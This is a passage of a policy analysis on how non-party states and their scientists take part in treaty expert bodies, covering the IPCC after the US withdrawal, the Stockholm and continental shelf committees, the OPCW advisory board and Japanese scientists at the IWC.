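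### Leaving a body that has no treaty

Any member state of the UN or the WMO can take part in the IPCC, which has no treaty to ratify or withdraw from. In January 2026 the United States announced it was leaving more than 60 international organisations, including the IPCC. The IPCC replied that participation remained open to all UN and WMO members, "with or without a formal announcement".

The United States is therefore an objecting state toward the IPCC, as it is toward the UN's AI panel, and could send a delegation to the next session without having to rejoin. The administration also plans to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty whose negotiations the IPCC informs. Leaving would make the United States a non-party to the convention but would not affect its right to attend IPCC sessions.

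The announcement changed little in practice, because American officials had stopped taking part eleven months earlier. The February 2025 plenary in Hangzhou, China, was the first the United States had ever missed, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*. Jim Skea, the IPCC's British chair, said afterwards that he had received no formal communication from Washington. American officials also missed the meetings in Lima in October 2025 and Bangkok in March 2026.

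Katherine Calvin was NASA's chief scientist and co-chair of the working group on mitigation, one of the IPCC's three working groups. NASA kept her from going to Hangzhou, and the administration fired her from the agency a few weeks later. She is still co-chair, although her government has also rejected the panel. Skea said "we see no route to her leaving that role", as quoted in Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work on Key Global Climate Reports*.

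### Universities take over the nominations

The federal government used to advertise for American authors, nominate them and pay for their travel, but it did none of this in 2025. That March, ten American universities and research institutions formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC to nominate authors instead. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), an association of Earth and space scientists, hosts the Alliance and runs its application portal.

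The Alliance invited applications from American citizens and anyone working at an American institution, according to AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025). The Alliance announced the call on 20 March and closed it on 4 April, in time for the IPCC's deadline later that month. Its founders were already registered observers. If they had needed to apply for that status first, they might have missed the deadline.

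AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* gives two figures for the Alliance's author nominations, 284 and 282. In August the Bureau appointed 55 authors from American institutions. If all 55 were Alliance nominees, about a fifth of its candidates were selected, compared with 18% of nominees worldwide. Some of the 55 may have been nominated by others, so the Alliance's success rate could be lower. But there is no sign that the Bureau penalized American candidates for lacking government support.

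In December 2025 the Alliance nominated another 33 experts for a report on methods for counting carbon dioxide removal. It and AGU have also raised money for travel. Americans writing a special report on cities have used philanthropic money to attend meetings in person.

### How many Americans are left

Inside Climate News, citing the IPCC's records, reports that the number of American authors fell from 210 in the fifth assessment cycle to 46 in the seventh. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) gives a figure of 55 for the seventh cycle, and the Alliance counts more than 70 people. The three figures probably differ because they cover different groups.

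Tandon counted authors by the country where they work and put Britain first, with 59 authors, 28 of whom are citizens of other countries. Inside Climate News, which seems to have counted mainly by citizenship, put the United States first. Daniele Visioni, an Italian-born climate scientist at Cornell University, would appear in Tandon's count but perhaps not in a count of American citizens.

The Alliance counts anyone who is an American citizen or based in the United States. It also counts committee members and does not limit its figure to the three main reports, so it can include the cities report's five American authors. It gives no breakdown, but a total above 70 is compatible with both smaller figures.

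| Assessment | All authors | US authors | US share | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | About 100 | – | Almost 30% | Tandon, by workplace |
| Fifth (2013–14) | 829 | 210 | Uncertain | Inside Climate News, method unclear |
| Sixth (2021–23) | 721 | 74 | 10% | Carbon Brief in 2018, cited by Tandon |
| Seventh (under way) | 664 | 55 | 8% | Tandon, by workplace |
| Seventh (under way) | 664 | 46 | 7% | Inside Climate News, probably by citizenship |

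The actual decline is probably smaller than the drop from 210 to 46. The fifth cycle also produced two special reports with more than 300 authors between them, and Inside Climate News does not say whether the 210 includes Americans who worked on those. The 46 covers only the three main reports.

Most of the fall in the American share of IPCC authors came before the withdrawal. The share fell from almost 30% to about 10% over six assessments, while the American government was still attending and the IPCC was recruiting many more authors elsewhere, including in developing countries. In the first assessment since the government stopped taking part, the share fell by about two more percentage points.

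If the United States had kept its share from the sixth assessment, it would have about 68 authors in the seventh instead of 55. The difference of 13 is a rough upper estimate of how many authors were lost because of the withdrawal, since the earlier decline might have continued anyway. Pamela McElwee of Rutgers University, who chairs the Alliance, also says that lost federal support does not explain the whole drop. She told Inside Climate News that the American total was as high as in the previous cycle, but the counts in the table don't support this.

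The withdrawal had a clearer effect on which Americans take part. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a federal agency, had supplied more IPCC authors than any other institution in the world. It had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, whose entry gives a retirement date of 30 April 2025. Trump had reportedly ordered NOAA's scientists to stop their IPCC work. NOAA accounts for seven of the 19 places American institutions lost between the two assessments.

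A government can keep its own employees off a panel much more easily than it can stop professors from joining, but professors are not entirely safe from pressure. In Inside Climate News' *What Top Climate Scientists Think of Trump's Treaty Withdrawals*, Visioni worries that the administration could treat IPCC authors as enemies of the state and keep him out of the country. Anna Harper, an IPCC author at the University of Georgia, has had similar thoughts. Neither described an actual reprisal, and both intended to continue.

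### What the scientists cannot replace

The Alliance's universities can nominate authors and attend plenaries as observers, but they have no part in the decisions. Kristie Ebi, a public health researcher at the University of Washington, said the American absence "binds our hands" in influencing the direction of a report. American authors can still shape the chapters, but they cannot block other governments' changes to the summary, which a government can do by withholding its consent.

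Visioni sees an advantage in this, because the administration can no longer press for wording that favours fossil fuels. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton, who sits on the Alliance's steering committee, regrets the withdrawal. He is less worried about such pressure, which he thinks is a familiar part of the process. Visioni may be right that the summaries will be stronger without American officials in the room, but the US government will find it easier to dismiss summaries it has not approved. Approval never legally obliged a government to act on the findings, though it did make them awkward to disown.

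American authors are unlikely to make up for this by persuading the administration themselves. John Christy, Alabama's state climatologist and a former IPCC lead author whom the Trump White House has often consulted, told Inside Climate News that he had seen "overwhelming bias" among the people selected. His complaint is about their opinions, so selecting more Americans would not resolve it.

The panel also lost staff support when NASA ended its funding for a technical support unit meant to help the report's authors, according to Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC*. Volunteers with full-time jobs cannot easily do the unit's work. In October 2026 Calvin's working group was still finishing its first draft while the other two were preparing theirs for review. Every timetable under discussion has the group's mitigation report coming out last, so this gap is not good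 evidence that the cut caused a delay.

American funding is harder for the IPCC to replace than American authors. The panel spends about $9 million a year, all from voluntary contributions, and the US withdrawal left a gap of about $2 million, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. The panel's trust fund has shrunk by roughly 30% in recent years, partly because of the withdrawal and partly because other countries' support has been uneven. Skea said in April 2026 that he had no "existential angst" about the finances. By June, however, the panel had received only 19% of its approved budget for the year, its deputy secretary told delegates, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

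The United States did not cause the whole shortage. Spending already exceeded contributions in 2024, according to a paper by the panel's secretariat (IPCC (2026)), and the American government was still taking part then. Some American support continued in October 2025, when a budget paper (IPCC (2025)) still listed the United States among the governments helping to run the panel's data centre.

Representatives of developing countries and economies in transition are the most exposed to the loss of American money, because most of the IPCC trust fund pays for them to attend meetings. When the fund shrinks, their participation falls first, according to the Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia Pacific*. American universities and philanthropists can send American scientists to meetings, but they have not replaced the US government's contribution to other participants' travel.

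### The suspended plenary

On 16 October 2026 Skea suspended a plenary in Addis Ababa after governments failed to agree on a timetable or a budget. He called the outcome a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The session was the sixth in a row without agreement on when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment.

The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. The review ends in late 2028, and European countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports out in time for it. India, Saudi Arabia and Russia lead a group that wants at least some of the reports later. The group says scientists and officials in developing countries need more time. But a former IPCC author told Carbon Brief that certain governments were trying to play down the science (*Ongoing failure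 to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*).

*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the four timetables that delegates in Addis Ababa kept out of seven. All four would publish the physical science report in April or May 2028. Two would finish the other reports by October 2028, and the other two would finish in February or July 2029. The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest timetable would deliver only the physical science report in time.

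The timetable had also become tied to the budget. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia had warned that delaying discussion of the timetable could leave the budget unapproved (Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*). In Addis Ababa, delegates discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one, which could have raised the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*. Some delegates from developing countries and small islands had to leave for their flights before the session ended.

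The headline of TRT World's *Countries alarmed as US withdrawal delays key UN climate assessment* attributes the delay to the US withdrawal, but the article reports only that governments voiced concern about delays after the Americans withdrew. The United States was present for the first two of the six failures, in Istanbul and Sofia in 2024. After Istanbul, an anonymous Indian official said the United States had pushed for early reports and other rich countries had gone along (Hindustan Times' *Concerned over bid to rush IPCC report* (2024)).

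Supporters of an early timetable may therefore have lost a persuasive ally when the United States left, though the Trump administration might well have sided with Saudi Arabia if it had attended. Losing American money made the panel's finances more fragile, but there is no good evidence that the American absence caused the deadlock.

Nearly 120 of the 664 authors responded with an open letter saying that they would keep working. They warned that an assessment cannot inform decisions made before it appears.

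The plenary resumed online on 1 December, and early on 4 December governments agreed a 2027 budget of about 10 million Swiss francs. Opponents of the early timetable had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work, a French diplomatic source said in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas de publicación*. They gave up after countries from five continents opposed them and China joined the majority. The source was on the winning side, but the account suggests that a large coalition that includes a major power can move a minority even under consensus rules. After the Bangkok session, Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) had noted that China and European countries could play bigger roles without the Americans.

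The agreement solves only part of the problem. Governments postponed funding for some of the meetings that the main reports depend on (UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań* (2026)) and deferred talks on the reports' timetable to a plenary in Singapore in March 2027. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the IPCC's press release "optimistic" and even "misleading", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He said work could continue, but under very difficult conditions.

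The plenary in Singapore will also consider the report on cities, the first of the current cycle. Five Americans are among its authors. If the US government stays away again, other governments will approve the report's summary without US participation.

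## Committees open only to experts from parties

The IPCC accepts American authors whatever their government does, but some treaties reserve the seats on their expert committees for experts from states that have joined. The Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the Chemical Weapons Convention all do this. Of the three, the United States has joined only the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it has no member on the Stockholm committee that reviews dangerous chemicals or the Law of the Sea commission that reviews claims to the seabed, though it has a large stake in the work of both.

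### The Stockholm Convention's review committee

Persistent organic pollutants are toxic chemicals that break down slowly and spread far from where people use them. The Stockholm Convention, which entered into force in 2004, requires its parties to eliminate or restrict the ones on an agreed list. The United States signed the convention but has never ratified it. Another 179 countries had ratified it when Pesticide Action Network published *Stockholm Convention and why POPs are important*, a campaigner's account of a committee meeting.

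When a party proposes adding a chemical, the review committee prepares a risk profile, which assesses the harm the chemical could do. If the case is strong enough, the committee also prepares a risk management evaluation, which compares ways of controlling the chemical. It then makes a recommendation to the parties, who decide whether to list the chemical.

The Stockholm Convention's *Establishment of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* gives the committee 31 members, who must be "government-designated experts in chemical assessment or management from Parties". The parties agree which governments will fill the seats. Each of those governments then designates an expert, and the parties confirm the appointment for four years. Unlike the rules of the UN's AI panel, the committee's terms of reference do not say that members serve in a personal capacity. They also leave it unclear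 whether a party could designate a foreigner, but a government outside the treaty cannot designate anyone.

Africa has eight seats, Asia and the Pacific eight, Latin America and the Caribbean five, and Central and Eastern Europe three. The other seven belong to "Western European and other States", a group of 29 that includes the United States. Only 19 of the 29 had joined the treaty by May 2005, when the parties set up the committee. The group's seven seats first went to Australia, Canada, Germany, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

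*Science, PIC and POPs*, a 2006 article by Pia Kohler, a specialist on the treaty, examines how governments negotiated this arrangement. It also covers the sister committee under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, which divides its 31 seats among the regions in the same way, according to the convention's *CRC Members*. According to Coggle's *LTW7*, a set of study notes on the article, Kohler studied how policymakers tried to make a small group of experts reflect the national, economic and geographic diversity of the countries with a stake in the problem, including those that benefit from it as well as those that suffer.

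Regional seats partly serve this aim, because African and Asian states together hold just over half the committee. But the committee admits only experts from parties, which excludes those from the United States, a major chemical producer. Experts from Canada or Germany may understand the American chemical industry well, but the US government did not choose them and has no reason to regard them as its own experts.

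### Taking part without a seat

The committee's meetings are open to observers, who can include officials from non-party states, companies and campaign groups. The committee may also invite up to 30 outside experts. It must first consult a roster of people designated by parties, but it can look elsewhere if nobody on the roster knows the subject. The terms don't restrict these experts' nationality, so the committee could invite an American toxicologist.

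An outsider could have an effect through the committee's working groups. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, the committee set up one such group to continue revising the draft risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins between meetings. These are industrial chemicals used in metalworking and plastics. Under the terms of reference, a committee member must chair such a group, but it may include observers and invited experts.

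An American official in that group could supply data on how much American factories produce, or argue that a measurement does not support the draft's conclusion. The convention's secretariat runs a programme to help both observers and parties submit information (the Stockholm Convention's *Supporting Effective Participation in the Work of the POPRC*). But when the draft returns to the full committee, only the 31 members decide what to recommend. The parties then make the final decision, in which the United States has no vote. This reduces but does not eliminate the risk that outsiders will shape rules their own state can ignore.

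The rule also has an odd effect on disclosure. Members and invited experts must sign a declaration of interest before they take part, but the terms do not require this of observers. A chemical company's employee may therefore face fewer questions as an observer than as an invited expert.

### The American continental shelf

Under the Law of the Sea Convention, a coastal state has rights to the resources of the seabed up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from its coast. Those rights extend further if the continent continues further underwater, as determined by detailed rules on the shape of the seabed and the thickness of its sediments. The international seabed lies beyond every country's shelf, and the convention declares it the common heritage of mankind, so a state that claims more shelf leaves less for everyone else.

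A party that claims continental shelf beyond 200 miles must send its data to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf. According to the United Nations' *Annex II. Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf*, the parties elect the commission's 21 geologists, geophysicists and hydrographers "from among their nationals" to serve five-year terms in a personal capacity. This wording is clearer than the Stockholm Convention's. France could not put an American who had worked in Paris all her life on the commission unless she was also a citizen of a party.

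The commission makes recommendations, and any limits a party sets on the basis of them are final and binding. Seven members first examine each submission in detail. Members who are nationals of the submitting state or have advised it cannot be among the seven, but they can still take part when the full commission considers the result. Approval requires a two-thirds majority.

The United States has never joined the convention. On 19 December 2023 it published its own continental shelf limits on the State Department's website, covering seven areas totalling about a million square kilometres, more than half of it in the Arctic. The work took two decades and included the largest offshore mapping effort in American history, according to *The Continental Shelf Beyond 200 Nautical Miles* (Baumert 2024). Baumert is a State Department lawyer but wrote the article in his own name.

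The American government says it followed the convention's scientific rules, which it regards as customary law that binds every state, but it did not send its data to the commission. In a July 2024 statement to the International Seabed Authority, which administers the international seabed, the United States (2024) said it had a full submission ready and would welcome a review. It also acknowledged that the parties disagreed about whether the commission should review a non-party's data, and said this had influenced its approach.

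The convention does not settle that disagreement. It describes the commission's task as advising "coastal States", which could include the United States, rather than "States Parties". But no state outside the convention has ever made a submission, and the parties discussed the question in 1998 without resolving it. Baumert adds that some countries would probably have protested an American submission, and the commission has sometimes declined to act on submissions that other states objected to.

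For the United States, the restriction on whose data the commission will examine matters more than the restriction on membership. The commission could review American data without an American member, and having one would not have settled whether it could accept the data.

The United States asked 17 outside experts to review its limits, and 14 of them were current or former members of the commission. Most countries use one or two such advisers, according to Baumert. One of the 14, David Mosher of Canada, called the limits "fairly conservative" in *Science*, although Canada and the United States still have to agree on boundaries where their shelves overlap.

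This was a serious scientific check but weaker than a formal review. The United States chose the experts and was free to ignore them, and Baumert concedes that they may not have agreed with every part of the result. In a formal review, seven members who had not advised the United States would have examined the data, and two-thirds of the commission would have had to approve their conclusions.

### How other states replied

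Russia objected first, in March 2024, when its representative told the Seabed Authority's council that Russia did not recognise the American limits and urged the United States to ratify the convention (Petrovich (2024), in *Statement by the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*). He complained that the United States claimed the convention's rights while ignoring its obligations. Parties must, for example, share revenue from mining on the outer shelf, a duty that non-parties do not appear to have.

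China supported Russia at the same meeting, and in April its foreign ministry called the American claim "illegal and invalid", according to Zhao's *Beijing slams Washington on illegal claims of demarcation of seabed* (2024). Both countries repeated their objections that summer. China's delegate said the United States could not expect the convention's benefits without ratifying it, according to Bloomberg News' *United States' claims to seabed face challenges* (2024).

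Few other governments seem to have commented in public. When an interviewer asked why Russia was alone in protesting, Maxim Musikhin, the head of the Russian foreign ministry's legal department, could name only China as an ally. He said that countries such as Canada were afraid to offend Washington (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Director of the Foreign Ministry Legal Department Maxim Musikhin's interview*, 2024). Other governments may also have stayed quiet because the limits are moderate. Musikhin himself says that the American areas nearest Russia lie on the American side of a boundary that the two countries agreed in 1990.

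Russia and China are rivals of the United States and would probably have found something to criticise anyway, but The Arctic Institute, a research organisation, thinks Russia's complaint has some basis, because the United States met all the convention's requirements for setting its limits except submitting its data. Musikhin is also correct that nobody has officially verified the American data, but the same is true of many parties' data. Canada submitted its Atlantic data in 2013 and still had about 20 submissions ahead of it in the queue when Baumert wrote.

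The dispute has since spread to mining. In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order on seabed minerals that covers areas beyond national jurisdiction as well as the American shelf. The Russian Federation (2025) noted in a July statement that the head of the Seabed Authority had expressed serious concern. Other states now have to worry that the United States might mine the international seabed, as well as about where it claims its shelf ends.

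### The chemical weapons board

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most explicit rule of the three. The head of the OPCW, the organisation that implements the treaty, appoints the 25 members of its Scientific Advisory Board from the parties' nominees. The OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) states that "only citizens of States Parties are eligible", and applies the same rule to the board's temporary working groups.

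This restriction limits the board very little, because only four UN members are outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The board may miss a good Israeli chemist, but it can recruit from the United States, Russia, China and every other country with a large chemical industry. Members of the board and its working groups came from 44 countries between 1998 and 2019, according to the OPCW's *Science Advice Diplomacy and Communication* (2019).

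| Body | Who may be a member | Who chooses | How outsiders can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm review committee | Government-designated experts "from Parties" | The parties | As observers or invited experts |
| Continental shelf commission | Nationals of parties | The parties, by a two-thirds vote | By commenting on other states' submissions |
| Chemical weapons board | Citizens of parties | The OPCW's Director-General, from the parties' nominees | As observers, with the Director-General's written approval |

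### Should the states bound by a treaty choose its advisers?

Parties want to control advice that may add to their obligations, which is a good argument for letting them make the appointments. It does not justify barring them from appointing an expert they trust from a state outside the agreement. The parties to the nuclear ban treaty can appoint such experts.

A nationality rule makes more sense if members are likely to favour their own countries. Musikhin, a senior Russian official, praised the two Russians who had served on the continental shelf commission for their contribution to "upholding the interests of the Russian Federation". Yuri Kazmin joined Russian delegations to the commission after he left it, and Ivan Glumov advised on Russia's submissions for many years. The convention allows members to advise states as long as the state names them and they stay out of the detailed examination,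 so this is not evidence that either man broke the rules. But Musikhin clearly saw them as useful to Russia, although they had served in a personal capacity.

If parties' own citizens can be this useful to their governments, the parties have reason to expect the same of outsiders. An American on the commission could help the United States while her government refused the convention's obligations. But the Russian example also weakens the case for a party-only rule, since the rule did not prevent it. The commission also bars members from examining their own country's submission, which addresses the conflict of interest more directly and could apply to outsiders too.

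The argument is more persuasive for the Stockholm committee because governments designate its members. An American designated by the US government would come close to representing a state that had refused the treaty. The parties can reasonably exclude such a person from the final decision on a recommendation while listening to her evidence.

### Do states join to get a seat?

A party-only rule might also persuade states to ratify by giving them a chance to put an expert on the committee. The best test is the first election to the continental shelf commission, which the convention required by May 1996 but the parties postponed until March 1997. Several delegates had argued that a credible commission needed a wide pool of candidates and that waiting would let more states join in time to nominate someone, according to the United Nations' *One-Year Election Deferral Favoured for Commission on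 Continental Shelf Limits* (1995).

The parties then made the incentive to join explicit. A state still joining could nominate a candidate provisionally, but the name would go on the ballot only if the state ratified by 5 February 1997. The UN wrote twice to states outside the convention and reminded them of the deadline in the second letter (the United Nations' *Election of the Members of the Commission on the Limits* (1997)).

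No state is known to have joined any of these three treaties to gain a seat, but Russia comes closest. It ratified on 12 March 1997, the day before the election was due to begin. This was five weeks after the deadline, but the parties elected Kazmin anyway, and the commission made him its first chair, according to AALCO, an Asian and African legal organisation. The election may well have affected when Russia ratified, but it is much less likely to explain why, because Russia had a huge Arctic shelf to claim and many other interests in the convention.

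The United States is strong evidence against the idea that states will join an agreement to gain a seat on its expert committee. Its representative spoke in the 1995 debate on postponing the election, so the government knew early on what it would miss. The convention has been before the Senate since 1994, but neither a seat on the commission nor the much larger benefit of secure rights to a million square kilometres of seabed has been enough to win ratification.

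The chance of a seat is also a weak incentive to join a treaty, because joining only makes a state eligible. A western state that ratified the Stockholm Convention in 2005 would have competed with 19 others for seven seats. Fewer than a quarter of the parties had supplied an expert to the chemical weapons board or its working groups in the first 21 years.

Measures that make exclusion less harmful to a state further weaken its incentive to join. The United States can send observers to the Stockholm committee and hire members of the continental shelf commission as advisers. The commission has also accepted American comments on submissions by Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and Russia, according to ICAS's *Some observations on the U.S. announced extended continental shelf outer limits*. A treaty could close these routes, but its parties would then lose American data and criticism to preserve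 an incentive that has not worked.

A party-only rule also creates a problem mainly for new treaties, because it leaves few candidates when few states have joined. In the 1995 debate, the continental shelf commission's founders thought this could damage the commission's credibility. They could wait a year because geology changes slowly and states had ten years to submit their data. The parties to a frontier AI treaty could not easily wait that long for advice.

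### Does exclusion protect confidential data?

The Stockholm committee's rule does little to keep information from non-parties. The committee has procedures for confidential data, but its meetings are open to observers and its reports are public. An American official can learn a great deal about the parties' thinking by attending.

Secrecy matters much more for the chemical weapons board, which may see confidential material about the treaty's inspections. The board meets in private, and each member signs a secrecy agreement. The Director-General can dismiss anyone who breaches it. The OPCW evidently did not think that limiting membership to citizens of parties was enough protection.

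Citizenship may still help protect confidential information. If a committee member leaks a document, the OPCW can raise the matter with her government, which has treaty obligations. A non-party government has no such obligations, and it might even have encouraged the leak. This is the best reason to keep experts from non-party states away from inspection data or the details of a company's unreleased AI model. It does not justify excluding them from reviews of published research, such as the IPCC's.

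Parties can also restrict who sees certain files without excluding anyone from the committee, as the EU's AI panel does with developers' documents. A treaty committee could admit an American to its general work but reserve confidential files for citizens of parties. She would then know less than her colleagues about some findings, and the parties would have to decide whether she should vote on them.

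## Japanese scientists in the whaling commission after Japan left

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) lets scientists from outside states attend its scientific meetings but gives them no part in the decisions. Japan left the whaling convention on 30 June 2019 to hunt whales commercially. Its scientists still attend the commission's Scientific Committee, where they present surveys and supply records of the whales Japan catches. Unlike the American scientists at the IPCC, they have their government's support.

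### What each kind of participant may do

Donovan and Hammond's *Scientific Committee Handbook* describes the committee's rules as they stood in about 2010. Member governments can send as many national delegates as they like. The head of each delegation has one vote, but the committee does not vote on scientific questions and only occasionally votes to choose its chair or vice-chair.

The convenors, who lead the committee's sub-groups, suggest inviting people whose expertise they need, and other scientists may ask to come at their own expense. The handbook does not limit invitations by nationality. Invited participants can take a full part in the scientific work but have no vote. They should be discreet about controversial recommendations, and the chair may rule them out of order.

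Scientists representing a non-party government attend as observers, at the chair's discretion. They receive the papers but may speak only if the chair specifically invites them to. As written, these rules are stricter than those of the Stockholm Convention's committee, whose working groups may include observers.

The committee tries to reach consensus. If a few members reject a conclusion that the others accept, they can put a statement in an annex, and the main report notes only that the statement exists. If the committee as a whole cannot agree, the report gives the views of "some" and "others" and records that the committee could not endorse the conclusion.

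Japan therefore lost little scientific influence when it lost its vote. It probably also lost the right to record a dissent, which it had valued, because observers are not members of the committee. In the IWC's *Statements on the Agenda*, annexed to the 2019 report, the Japanese delegation said it would not provide data on small whales and dolphins or join discussions about them because it considered these species outside the commission's jurisdiction.

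### Research whaling and its reviewers

The commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Four states, including Japan and Norway, lodged objections and so were not bound by it, but Japan later withdrew its objection, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). Norway kept its objection, so it can hunt commercially and remain a member.

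Japan turned to Article VIII of the convention, which allows governments to give their nationals permits to kill whales for research. It began an Antarctic programme in the 1987/88 season, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research's *Scientific contribution from JARPA/JARPAII/NEWREP-A* (2017), and later added one in the North Pacific. The Tokyo-based institute ran the hunts. Opponents saw them as disguised commercial whaling because the meat was sold, and the commission repeatedly called on Japan to stop issuing permits.

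The Scientific Committee had to review each permit but could not refuse one. For years the scientists who had proposed a hunt joined the discussion of its merits, and the committee rarely reached a unanimous view. In 2009 it moved the first stage of the review to a small panel of invited experts, who could come from inside or outside the committee. The first panel examined the North Pacific programme. Japan's scientists gave short presentations in the morning and answered questions, and the panel then worked without them for the rest of the day. Under the new timetable, the scientists behind a programme could reply in writing before the full committee discussed the panel's report.

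This reform separated the reviewers from the people whose work they judged, without excluding anyone by nationality. But Japan could still ignore the reviews, and the Antarctic programme then in progress was stopped only after Australia sued. In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the programme's permits were not "for purposes of scientific research". The judges accepted that the programme could broadly be called scientific, but found that its design, including the number of whales to be killed, was not reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

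Japan then planned new research hunts, and the committee questioned those too. It said Japan needed to do more work to show how much killing whales would improve their conservation and management, according to *Main items pointed out by the IWC's Scientific Committee (SC)*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Japan promised to simulate the expected benefits and test non-lethal methods.

In 2018 Japan proposed a compromise that would have let supporters and opponents of whaling coexist in the commission. The other members rejected it, and that December Japan gave notice that it would leave. In its *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020), the Government of Japan blamed members with "zero tolerance" for whaling and promised to end both research hunts and keep attending the committee as an observer.

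### Attendance since the withdrawal

The IWC's *List of Participants* for 2022 names 31 observers from Japan, more than any member state's delegation. The United States had 27 delegates. But the committee met online that year, so attending cost almost nothing, and the 31 included two interpreters and 11 officials, three of them from the Ministry of Justice.

Japan's group shrank to eight when the committee met in person in Bled, Slovenia, in 2023, according to the IWC's *List of Participants* for that year. Only one of the eight was an official. In 2024, the Institute of Cetacean Research sent three scientists as observers (Institute of Cetacean Research 2024), though other Japanese bodies may also have sent people.

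| Meeting | Observers from Japan | Researchers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, online | 31 | 18 |
| 2023, Bled | 8 | 5 |
| 2024, Bled | At least 3 | At least 3 |

The committee did not hold a full meeting in 2025, and the next was due to open in Bled on 27 April 2026, according to the IWC (2026).

The institute's scientists, though only observers, presented ten papers in 2023 and ten in 2024, most of them on surveys and whale numbers. Either the chair routinely invites them to speak or the rules have loosened since 2010.

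Japan's scientists now lead less of the committee's work. In 2010 Toshihide Kitakado, Hidehiro Kato and Luis Pastene, all working in Japan, convened three of its 14 sub-groups. In 2023 Kitakado was the only one left, among 16 sub-groups. Comparing two years is not enough to establish a trend, and the withdrawal may not explain the difference.

### Government scientists and independent scholars

Ten of the 18 researchers among Japan's observers in 2022 worked for the Institute of Cetacean Research. Five came from the Fisheries Resources Institute, a state research body, and three from the Tokyo University of Marine Science and Technology. The ten from the Institute of Cetacean Research have the clearest interest in defending Japanese whaling, because their employer ran the research hunts and still surveys whales for the government.

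A university post does not prove that a scientist is independent. Joji Morishita, one of the three from the Tokyo university, had earlier been Japan's commissioner at the IWC. He had spent years arguing for Japanese whaling, so his record is a better guide to his independence than his employer is.

Kitakado is closer to an independent scholar. He attended as an invited participant in 2022 and 2023, so he did not officially represent Japan. The group he convened in 2023 models ecosystems, including what whales eat and whether they compete with one another. The subject is sensitive because supporters of whaling have argued that whales eat fish that people could catch. But Kitakado led the group with Megan Ferguson, an American delegate, and Natalie Kelly, an Australian delegate, so he could not easily have steered it towards Japan's position.

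The committee's categories do not reliably separate the two kinds of scientist. Koji Matsuoka of the Institute of Cetacean Research was an invited participant in 2022 and headed Japan's observers in 2023. Hiroto Murase, a scientist at the Tokyo university, was an observer in 2022 and an invited participant in 2023. Both kept the same nationality and continued to work on surveys that Japan helped fund.

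A conflict-of-interest rule would therefore have to be based on what a scientist does. Ukraine objected to the Russian on the UN's AI panel on these grounds, citing his job. The committee's panels on research whaling came close to this approach. They kept a programme's own scientists out of the discussion of its merits, but a Japanese scholar with no part in the programme could have served as a reviewer.

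### Surveys and catch records

Japan has largely kept its promises on data. The IWC's *Report of the Scientific Committee (SC69A)* (2023) lists what the commission's staff had received since the previous year's meeting. Japan had sent a record of each whale it caught commercially in the North Pacific in 2022, as well as the list's only new data from a sighting survey.

That survey was part of POWER, a joint programme in which the committee designs the research and Japan provides a ship and crew. The 2023 cruise lasted 70 days. In 2024 the programme entered the Arctic Ocean for the first time, with two American and two Japanese researchers on board, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research. Matsuoka convened the group that planned it, so the committee had given an observer's employer a large part in one of its programmes.

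Japan also surveys whales in the Antarctic without killing them. The survey cruises use the committee's methods and cover two-thirds of the Antarctic Ocean, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research.

Some of the cooperation is with Australia, which won a court case against Japan in 2014 over whaling in the Antarctic. In 2023, Michael Double, the head of Australia's delegation, wrote a paper with Matsuoka and others on the number of blue whales there.

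Governments that belong to the commission do not always share data. Every member is supposed to send the committee a progress report on its research, but only 15 governments, or 16% of the membership, had done so before the 2023 meeting. Japan submitted one even though it no longer had to. When it was a member, it had refused to provide data on small whales and dolphins.

### Who checks Japan's catch limits?

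Japan sets its own catch limits using the Revised Management Procedure, a method that the committee developed for commercial whaling. The procedure calculates a limit from past catches and estimates of whale numbers. The committee runs simulations to test whether the limits would still be safe if some of the assumptions were wrong, and repeats the tests when there is new evidence.

These tests matter because a low catch limit can still harm a small population. Suppose 10,000 whales in an area belong to two separate populations, one of 9,500 and one of 500. An annual limit of 100 is 1% of the total, but hunters working where the smaller population gathers could kill a fifth of it in a year. The committee has studied this kind of problem in the minke whales off Japan for many years.

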